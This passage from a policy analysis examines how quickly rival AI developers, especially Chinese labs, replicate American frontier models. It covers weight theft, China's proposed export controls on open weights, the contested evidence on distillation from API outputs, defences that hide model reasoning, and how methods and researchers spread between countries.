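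Outsiders might not notice if a developer used stolen weights. K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes in a similar style to Claude Fable, which McGuire takes as signs of distillation. A model trained on stolen weights would probably show the same signs, so investigators would struggle to tell whether its developer had copied the weights or only queried the original model through fake accounts.

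This wouldn't happen after every theft. An intelligence agency that wanted to find software flaws before anyone else would have good reason to keep the stolen model from companies and the public. Weight theft matters most to the wider industry when the thief wants commercial success or national technological progress, and when companies in the thief's country still publish their best models.

### Whether the best Chinese models will stay open

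Chinese companies have so far had good business reasons to publish weights. Open release brings start-ups attention, investors and staff, and it lets other companies run the models when the developer lacks the chips to serve every customer (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Competition has also pushed companies towards open release. Baidu opened its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, even though its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models.

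Alibaba has alternated between withholding and publishing the weights of its most powerful models. Earlier in 2026 it kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed. Webster thinks this was probably because Alibaba has a large cloud business and wants customers to use it. In August it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first open Max model. On November 16 it launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights (Stan 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba says it will still publish smaller Qwen4 models.

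By then the government had also become involved. On October 16, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls that would require a licence to send the core technology of leading AI models abroad, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would fall under the rules if it met any one of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP
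- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance or usage

No Chinese model was near the compute threshold, since the largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The other conditions would affect the leading models much sooner. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has only 552 billion, but its popularity could bring it under the rules. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reports that V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

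The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rules become final. MiniMax released M3.1 Flash's weights a week after the announcement, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, as PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports, although the model is well above the size threshold. The public consultation ended on November 15, one day before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max. Alibaba may have been responding to the draft, but it had also closed its best model earlier in the year, before the draft existed.

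Observers disagree about how far Beijing wants to restrict open models. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that the government is showing it could cut off the supply but isn't doing so now. ChinaTalk points to a temporary registration system that took effect immediately and will let officials see what companies are exporting before the rules are settled. It is not yet clear whether posting weights online counts as an export. The registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which could cover it.

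Two months before the draft, Webster expected officials to restrict open releases only if the security risks outweighed the economic and diplomatic benefits and no milder remedy existed. He added that officials might wait because Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, so they can expect American developers to run into any new danger first, leaving China time to stop a release.

Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models. Alibaba, for example, removed training data meant to improve attack skills but kept data for finding and fixing software flaws. An open Chinese model may therefore match an American one on general tests but still be a poor substitute for it in cyberattacks.

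The draft rules would affect foreigners most. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the rules wouldn't stop Chinese companies from building better models or the Chinese state from using them, and that foreign customers could still pay to use the models online. China's replication lag might grow somewhat if its companies could no longer study one another's best models, unless the government arranged for them to share privately.

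A country that relies on downloaded models would be in a much worse position. Without Chinese releases, its best option in November 2026 would have been Inkling 2 Small, which scored 15 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro. So it would have more to gain from stealing a frontier model, whether from an American company or a Chinese one.

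## How much of the catch-up depends on the outputs of American models

Premise 2 is that rivals catch up without any help the leader could cut off. Most of the dispute over it concerns distillation, which requires access to a model's answers but not to its weights, so, as CNAS points out, American developers' efforts to guard their weights do nothing to stop it. By the highest estimates, distillation gains Chinese developers six or seven months, and their lag would roughly double without it. Sceptics expect a much smaller effect.

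### What a model's answers can teach another model

When a language model writes, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one. In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the whole list of probabilities from a "teacher". If the teacher gives token *v* the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), training reduces

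−Σ p(v) ln q(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Customers of a commercial model normally see only the token it picked, v*, so a student learning from those answers can only reduce −ln q(v*). Suppose the teacher gives one word a 60 percent chance and another 30 percent. The original method gives the student both numbers at once. A company buying answers sees a single word, and would have to ask many times to work out the proportions.

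Nathan Lambert makes this distinction in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects. He thinks "synthetic data" better describes what companies now do through an API, the channel by which other software queries a model. A thief with the weights could use the original method, because anyone who runs the model can calculate its probabilities for any text.

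Ordinary answers are still useful at several stages of training. According to CNAS, a stronger model can write new training examples, provide step-by-step reasoning that teaches the student model how to work through a problem, clean training data by finding errors and duplicates, and grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading is most valuable for work that no simple program can check, such as translating a large codebase into another programming language without breaking any feature.

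A model trained on another model's outputs, a process called distillation, usually ends up weaker than the original. The White House accused Chinese organisations of industrial-scale distillation in April 2026, but its memo acknowledged that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026).

### What the experiments found

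DeepSeek provided the best public measurements by distilling its own model. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers, without any reinforcement learning. Epoch AI compares the results by size:

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition problems) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
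| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, even the smallest student reached most of the teacher's score. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, it scored little above the 25 percent that guessing among four options would earn. The 32B student used almost as many weights per token as R1 but still scored nine points lower on GPQA-Diamond, perhaps because R1 has 671 billion weights in total and can store more knowledge.

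DeepSeek also tried training the 32B Qwen model with reinforcement learning instead. That version scored 47 percent on the AIME, far below the distilled version's 72.6 percent. For a small model, training on a stronger model's outputs worked better than reinforcement learning and cost much less. It can also produce large gains over having no reasoning training. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small model whose score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model.

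An earlier experiment had much worse results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged the imitations competitive with the original. But more targeted tests showed that imitation had closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. The imitations had learned ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy, and the paper concluded that developers would do better to improve their base models.

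The amount and kind of data probably explain much of the difference. The 2023 experiment used at most 150 million tokens, mostly without long reasoning, whereas Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion. The Qwen2.5 models were also much better before distillation. Both experiments suggest that distillation works best for a specific skill that the base model is nearly ready to learn, and worst for broad knowledge.

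How much distillation shortens the replication lag depends on how much computing power it saves. Epoch AI finds that the saving depends heavily on the test. A distilled Qwen model needed at least a hundred times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on MATH, but only several times less on GPQA-Diamond. A company trying to match a frontier model needs the saving across everything the model can do, and there is less evidence for a saving that broad.

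One clue to how much distillation helps is Olmo 3, an open model from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of how the institute built it, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models are another clue, since they probably have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test factual recall.

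Epoch AI concludes that distillation could reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It holds this view weakly, partly because one clue concerns training tokens and the other weights, and neither converts neatly into compute.

A newer experiment tested how much it matters whether a student model sees its teacher's hidden reasoning. OpenAI gave one copy of the student the teacher's exact reasoning on programming and defensive cyber tasks. Another copy saw only what ordinary customers see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's use of software tools. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains the design, and OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports the results. After fine-tuning, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, which Asianet Newsable's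 *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies as reinforcement learning, it did better only when both students could use the most inference compute tested, and the student without the exact reasoning did better when they had less.

OpenAI takes this result as support for hiding reasoning, but it also means that a rival that never sees the reasoning may lose less than expected, particularly if it does its own reinforcement learning afterwards. The study didn't include a student that had learned nothing from the teacher, so it can't show how much the visible answers helped.

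### What American developers allege

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models. A Fudan University memo on the dispute (2026) notes that Anthropic treated distillation as a national security issue from the start. By September, its accusations covered five Chinese companies and more than ten times as many messages as in the February accusation. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives Anthropic's count for Alibaba, which made up most of the new total. OpenAI's accusation concerned attempts in July to extract hidden reasoning, and The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives the numbers.

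| Accuser | Accused | Alleged activity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 exchanges | Interconnects |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million exchanges | Interconnects |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | More than 13 million exchanges | Interconnects |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | More than 151 million messages in three months | 80,000 Hours |
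| Anthropic, September 2026 | Five Chinese companies, total | More than 180 million messages in five months | Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | A group including people associated with Moonshot | 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on July 24 and 25 | The Tribune |

OpenAI attributed only a core cluster of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether one actor was behind all of it. It had fully disrupted the campaign by July 28. In November, OpenAI also named DeepSeek and said it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week. According to CNAS, Google has reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts without naming the company behind it.

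Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports the denial and adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was "too early" to say whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, so the spike in activity that OpenAI detected on July 24 and 25 can't explain K3's launch scores. The lower-volume activity that began on July 1 came too late to matter much.

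Several other leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). China's government also denies the American accusation and has threatened countermeasures if Washington uses the issue to contain Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI, China Closes the Technology* (2026). The Tom's Hardware article also notes a claim in the South China Morning Post that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

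The companies making the accusations compete with the developers they accuse, and only the accusers can see the account records. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Anthropic also wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation "to secure our lead". The exact counts therefore call for caution, but other evidence suggests that the practice is real and common. A team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 to say that OpenAI had created it, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. This is suggestive at best, since a model can pick up such statements from web pages.

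ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, is a better witness because he has no reason to exaggerate. He banned the company's AI division from distilling outside models, which suggests that its researchers wanted to do it. One reported motive was to avoid angering the White House. But the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation only reproduces what Claude can already do, so it would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it hard to get ahead.

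CNAS argues that companies in a competitive market wouldn't put this effort into distillation unless it helped them. It cites Anthropic's report that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. This shows that MiniMax valued the new model's outputs, but not how many months later it would have finished its own models without them.

### Where the 13-month estimate comes from

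The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to estimate those months. ChinaTalk described IFP's reasoning in a December 2026 article on what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. IFP starts from an American advantage of roughly 16 times in computing power, even after counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP expects an advantage of that size to produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, from scarce evidence such as the R1 experiments, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. That leaves a lag of 6.5 months, close to what Epoch AI measures.

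80,000 Hours describes the effect as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which makes it possible to reconstruct the arithmetic. A factor of 16 is four doublings. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, and every doubling is worth the same, then one doubling is worth 3.25 months. The time that distillation recovers is therefore

3.25 × log₂(compute saving)

A fourfold saving gives 3.25 × 2 = 6.5 months. Epoch AI's estimate of "several-fold but probably not tenfold" is consistent with a fourfold saving but provides little independent confirmation, because both estimates rely on R1.

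The estimate depends on those small-model results applying to frontier models, and it could be too high or too low. The Qwen results show that larger students learn more from a teacher, so a company with a very large base model might gain more than DeepSeek's small students did. But a strong student also has less left to learn. R1-Zero, which was trained without examples of reasoning, scored 77.9 percent on the AIME, higher than any of the distilled Qwen models.

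If lack of compute should put China 13 months behind and it is actually 6.5 months behind, all its advantages together are worth 6.5 months. By attributing all of that to distillation, the calculation also implies that published research, recruitment and Chinese engineers' own inventions give China no net advantage. This could be true if American companies gain just as much from them. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, whose view ChinaTalk adopts, sees little reason to expect companies with less compute to invent better methods faster, because companies with more compute can run more experiments.

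ChinaTalk estimates that the total benefit of following is somewhat larger than 6.5 months. It prefers to call this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. A follower can wait for others to show which methods work, and it can buy training data and practice tasks for reinforcement learning more cheaply once they are no longer new. If their price falls to a tenth within a few months, a company that waits can spend the savings elsewhere. Followers would keep these savings even if distillation were blocked.

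But ChinaTalk also thinks the true lag is about two months longer than the gap between public releases suggests, because American companies hold on to finished models for longer. Together, the two adjustments are hard to reconcile with IFP's 13 months. If the true lag is nine months, distillation and every other kind of drafting combined can account for only four months of catch-up, unless the shortage of compute sets China back by more than 13 months.

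Other estimates are similar. In a separate report from August 2026, IFP put the American compute advantage at about 10 times and the lead at about 8 months, and said that countering distillation could add about 7 more months. The last figure came from "a US industry estimate", so the accusers may have supplied it. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. The agreement on a rough doubling is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody outside the companies has data that could prove any of the estimates wrong. CNAS says that even with that data, a proper test would require training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

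### Why Millidge and Lambert expect less

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, strongly disagrees that Chinese progress would slow much without American outputs. He accepts that distillation is useful and says that Zyphra does it too. But he mainly argues that companies use distilled data mostly to get a model started on reasoning, while the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In that stage the model learns from its own attempts, and mixing in another model's answers does harm because the model wouldn't have produced them itself.

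Distilled examples give a model the first successes that reinforcement learning needs, but Millidge says a developer can get these more slowly by having the model attempt each problem many times, fine-tuning it on the best answers and repeating. This uses more compute, but it works, and R1-Zero started reinforcement learning without any examples at all. In Millidge's experience, a weak start rarely holds a project back. The harder problems are building varied tasks that the model can't cheat on, making the automatic checks reliable, and keeping the training system efficient, and a developer has to solve all of these itself.

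Millidge also argues that American companies do something similar. They pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have scientists, doctors and financial experts solve problems and write down their reasoning, which he calls distilling from humans. China has plenty of such experts, but he thinks its companies use American models because that is much cheaper and less trouble, and that without those models they would pay more and wait longer for similar data. CNAS draws the opposite conclusion, taking the small size of China's expert-data industry as a sign of how much its developers depend on distillation. Both can be right if the dependence is real today but would fade within a year or two of a cut-off.

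Lambert's view is more mixed. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on V4, and suspected that a small team had collected them without much of the company knowing. He took Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the two companies would have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly through MiniMax. That is enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. By comparison, Olmo 3, which he worked on, had a fine-tuning set of about 20 billion tokens.

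Still, he calls quantity a crude measure. Adding a particular teacher model's answers sometimes makes a student model worse, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand, so a company has to experiment to find out which data help. He sees distillation mainly as a way to buy computing power. A Chinese company may have more money than it can spend on chips, and paying for answers from an American model lets it use American chips indirectly.

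Like Millidge, Lambert thinks distillation matters less now that the best models need large-scale reinforcement learning. Most of the computing power in that stage goes to generating the model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. He concludes that distillation isn't crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training, and that its effect would not be easy to measure in months. He also thinks a student model may be able to overtake its teacher. He believes Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained much of its strength through distillation from Anthropic's larger Opus models, yet it was the company's best model for a time. In *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, he later warned against hasty laws because loose talk of "attacks" could make a common research technique look like a crime.

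Kyle Chan, who considers the distillation campaigns serious and wants to prevent them, told Congress that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain China's progress.

The weak point in the dissenters' case is the claim that reinforcement learning doesn't depend on other companies' models. A model in training can't learn well from another model's attempts, but a stronger model can still grade the attempts it makes itself. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude this way, to score answers against written criteria. Such grading matters more as training moves from contest mathematics to long tasks that no program can check. American developers now use more than half of their computing power on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. Rivals don't have to repeat that computation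 to get whatever they can learn from the finished models.

Neither Millidge nor Lambert estimates how many months distillation saves. If it saved a large Chinese developer only a third of its compute, it would be worth just under two months by IFP's scaling. That figure is compatible with most of what Millidge and Lambert say, and the public evidence isn't enough to rule it out.

### What tighter defences have done so far

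Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences in the second half of 2026. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, and that it might give up about 5 to 7 percent of its revenue as a result. OpenAI says that in its tests, automated attacks recovered a model's hidden reasoning from an earlier request 54 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

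These are large reductions, but they don't measure how much capability rivals have lost. If the 180 million messages that Anthropic counted fell by 90 percent, 18 million would remain, more than the total in its February accusation. A 99 percent cut would leave 1.8 million messages, or 18 to 45 billion tokens at Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per message, still several times the amount needed to distil R1. The value of what remains depends on how well the distiller chooses its questions. Rivals also keep what they have already collected, though it loses value as better models appear.

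Hiding a model's reasoning protects some skills better than others. ChinaTalk explains that when a model does programming work, its edits and other actions usually have to reach the customer's computer, so the customer sees them even if the reasoning stays hidden. A rival can test whether the code works and train on the successful examples. Chinese models are also closest to American ones in programming, the skill most useful for building better AI.

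It is too early to see a clear effect of the new defences against distillation on Chinese releases. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters linked Z.ai's postponement of its GLM models to reduced access to chips, so the delay is weak evidence about distillation. DeepSeek's reported trouble with the defences is more direct evidence, but it comes from a single press report. Models released in late 2026 may also have finished much of their training before the defences took effect.

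Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they raise the cost or lower the quality of the resulting models. It adds that governments may need broader policies. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely while a developer sells access through an API. A developer could offer its best model only inside its own products, but he doubts any leading laboratory would give up the API business for long.

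### The lag as a policy choice

If IFP is right, American companies and their government partly determine how long replication takes. They can lengthen the lag by restricting who uses a new model, delaying its release, or accepting lower revenue as a result of stricter checks. The length of the lag affects how much delaying theft is worth. The table starts from a lag of 6.5 months and applies IFP's scaling to different estimates of how much compute rivals save through distillation. The last column shows how much longer a rival would go without an equal model if better security delayed a successful theft from month 1 to month 12.

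| Compute saving from distillation | Months it recovers | Lag if distillation ended | Months denied by better security |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.9 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| 4-fold (IFP) | 6.5 | 13 | 11 |
| 6-fold (Epoch AI's upper bound from Olmo 3) | 8.4 | 14.9 | 11 |

On IFP's estimate, ending distillation would double the number of months that a rival loses to a year of good security. Even on a reading close to the dissenters', it would add about two months. These are upper limits, because no defence is likely to stop distillation entirely and Chinese companies would adapt. They could hire experts to write training data or, as ByteDance's founder wants, develop their own methods. A cut-off might therefore lengthen the lag most in its first year or two.

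Release dates matter for the same reason. Rivals can't distil a model that its developer keeps in-house, though they can go on learning from older ones. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies holding each model back for an extra six months. If drafting behind American models gains China about six months, Chinese developers would be set back by roughly as long as the American releases were delayed, and the true gap might hardly change.

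A developer that blocks distillation without improving the security of its weights also gives its most capable rivals a stronger reason to steal them. A state that steals a model in month 1 saves 5.5 months if it would otherwise have lagged by 6.5 months, and 12 months if it would have lagged by 13. The stolen model would also give the state everything the defences had withheld, including the hidden reasoning and the full probabilities that no customer sees.

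## How ideas and researchers move between developers

A rival that lost all access to American models' answers could still learn how American companies build the models. This is harder to prevent than weight theft because a research idea is so small. DeepSeek's reasoning training method fits in one sentence: have the model answer each question many times, and reward the answers that beat the group's average. As Brundage points out, an employee can carry such an idea in their head and pass it on in a sentence or two. Nobody could do this with a model's weights, since writing down a trillion of them at one per second would take about 32,000 years.

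Keeping methods secret also hinders research more than keeping weights secret. Most researchers can do their jobs without access to the weights file, but they need to know what their colleagues have tried. If a company separates them into teams that can't share their work, fewer people look at each problem. Brundage adds that American companies can't require security clearances for everyone, because too many of their key staff are not US citizens.

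### How an idea gets out

Developers give away many ideas through papers and open releases. *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (University of Virginia, 2025) notes that many proprietary systems build on academic work that anyone can read. Released code also saves followers engineering work. Nvidia published Megatron-LM, a program for training large language models across many chips. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* traces much of the code behind several early rivals to GPT-3, including models from Meta and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, back to Megatron-LM.

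Published code seems to help most when the follower has few engineers. According to one retrospective estimate, if OpenAI had published its code for training GPT-3, the volunteer group EleutherAI would have finished its GPT-NeoX-20B model about two months sooner, but Meta would have finished its GPT-3 equivalent only about two weeks sooner. Developers can also slow the spread of ideas by delaying publication. OpenAI could probably have published its GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind could have published its Gopher model paper nine months earlier. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* recommends that leading developers talk privately about disclosing fewer of their key insights.

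Unpublished ideas spread through job changes and conversation. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the safety organisation Redwood Research, the author guesses that an AI company's private information is about as useful as all the semi-public information, including rumours, that will be available 2.5 months later. Company staff the author asked gave a similar median answer. The author is interested in AI safety research, so the figure doesn't directly measure how much time a competitor would save. The author also doubts that the companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind despite having less compute and worse data.

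Some methods leave developers through theft. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* cites the arrest of a Chinese national accused of taking key AI code from Google in 2022 and 2023.

Finally, a rival can learn that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after one had shown it could be done. OpenAI's o1 showed rivals that reasoning models were possible, and Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, a well-equipped competitor needed very little besides the news. Security measures can't prevent this once the public can use a model, but a developer can prevent it for as long as it keeps a breakthrough entirely to itself.

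### How long it takes

One well-documented case of a team rebuilding an unpublished method comes from biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar system called RoseTTAFold. The team knew AlphaFold 2's broad design, but not its exact architecture, the error measure DeepMind trained it to reduce, or its new training techniques. DeepMind published those details on July 15, 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

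The copy was less accurate than the original. On an average score for how closely predicted shapes match real ones, Epoch AI reads RoseTTAFold's result as 80.3 percent and AlphaFold 2's as 90.2 percent, which puts RoseTTAFold about twice as far from a perfect score. Epoch AI also estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute, which may explain part of the difference. Someone who had stolen AlphaFold 2's weights would have had its full accuracy immediately.

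For language models, researchers mostly have to infer the speed of diffusion from the lag itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. In simplified form, the follower's speed is

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

where δ (delta) sets how quickly the leader's knowledge reaches the follower. The further behind the follower is, the more there is to copy.

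To illustrate what this implies for theft, suppose we measure capability in months of the leader's progress. The follower stays six months behind, and its own research would move it forward at half the leader's speed. Diffusion must then supply the other half, so δ × 6 = 0.5, and δ is 1/12 per month. These numbers are illustrative, and they hold the speed of the follower's own research constant, whereas the paper lets it grow.

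| Situation | Months until the follower reaches today's frontier |
|---|---|
| The leader continues and its ideas keep spreading | 6 |
| The leader stops, but its existing ideas keep spreading | 8.3 |
| The leader's ideas stop spreading completely | 12 |

Under these assumptions, perfect secrecy about methods would double the replication lag. The follower takes longer when the leader stops because the follower has less left to copy as it catches up. This is another reason the lag measured on benchmarks can differ from the time a follower needs to match a particular model. The half-speed assumption is the weak point of the exercise because outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a follower's progress comes from its own ideas.

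Patent records suggest that some know-how stays where it began. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) measures how far patenting has spread beyond the cities that pioneered it, and finds that AI patents are more geographically concentrated than other patents in both countries. In the United States, the spread of AI patenting rose through the mid-2000s and then levelled off. This concentration fits the idea that people learn much by working near one another. But patents record where inventors work, and a company elsewhere may use an idea without patenting anything.

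### Why copying may not close the gap

Epoch AI accepts that methods spread but doubts that this can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. One reason is that ideas flow in both directions. Leading companies read the academic literature and their poorer competitors' papers. DeepSeek publishes its methods in more detail than American companies do, so the leaders may now learn more from published research than they contribute to it. Researchers also move in both directions. Some have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral, while many others leave universities for companies with far more chips.

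Copying an idea also leaves a follower with much of the work to do. A new training run takes roughly three months, and the follower has to find out which methods work on its own models and data. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. If the leaders' ideas arrived ready to use, these companies could skip many of those experiments. But some of the experiments may be attempts at original inventions, so the computing power they use doesn't show exactly how much work a copied idea still requires.

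Economists have tried to measure such spillovers in other industries. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a company's market value rose 2 to 3 percent when other companies working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10 percent. Epoch AI says market value isn't comparable with AI capability, but it sees nothing in the result to suggest that a company could rely entirely on its rivals' research.

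A follower could still get ahead by inventing better methods. A shortage of chips gives it a reason to look for savings, and a risky idea takes less compute to try when the training run is small. DeepSeek, for example, developed a memory-saving design and GRPO, which other developers now use or study. Epoch AI nevertheless expects richer companies to invent faster, because they have more chips for experiments and benefit more from some inventions. The Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, saves a larger share of compute as training runs get bigger. OpenAI and Google produced most of the landmark advances, including reasoning models. Even if those advances didn't require enormous computing power, Epoch AI finds it telling that poorer companies didn't make them first.

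### Counting researchers

Followers need people who can turn a leaked idea into a working model. The longest-running data on their locations come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the now-closed think tank MacroPolo, compared samples of NeurIPS authors from 2019 and 2022. *The Economist* applied the same method to authors from 2025 in *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*.

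| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in the sample | 675 | 867 | Almost 4,000 |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | About 50% |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Chinese graduates who stayed in China | About a third | 58% | 68% |

MacroPolo uses the country of an author's first degree as a stand-in for origin, and reports a 7 percent margin of error for its samples, which is much smaller than the changes since 2019. Uneven attendance is a bigger problem. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while America's best researchers increasingly work for companies that keep their results secret. NeurIPS papers are therefore good evidence of the supply of skilled researchers in China, but weak evidence of where the people who know how to train a frontier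 model work.

American institutions also depend on graduates of Chinese universities. In the 2025 sample, about 35 percent of authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, as many as had one from the United States. Only 15 percent of the 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree, but that list includes marketing and design staff.

### Who stays and who returns

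Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had earned their first degree in China and were studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* reports a similar pattern from earlier years, when nine out of ten Chinese students who completed American AI doctorates through 2018 stayed in the United States for at least five years.

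The ten who left include Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and founded Moonshot in 2023. A lot of ability can therefore move even when 87 percent of researchers stay, because the founder of one of China's strongest developers counts as only one person in a hundred.

Data on DeepSeek's staff seem to show the opposite. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, to look up everyone who wrote the company's first five papers. Of the 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had some American affiliation, and 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States. In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, they extended the analysis to seven papers. Of the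 271 authors, 145 had only worked or studied at Chinese institutions, and 70 percent of those who had moved between countries had ended up in China.

The 70 percent isn't a rate of return, because a survey of a Chinese company's staff misses researchers who stayed in the United States. If 1,000 Chinese researchers trained there and only 100 went home, such a survey could include only people from the 100, and it would show that nearly everyone with American training had returned. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and counted who left, which is the right way to measure retention, but their sample can't include anyone who arrived after 2019 or who never came.

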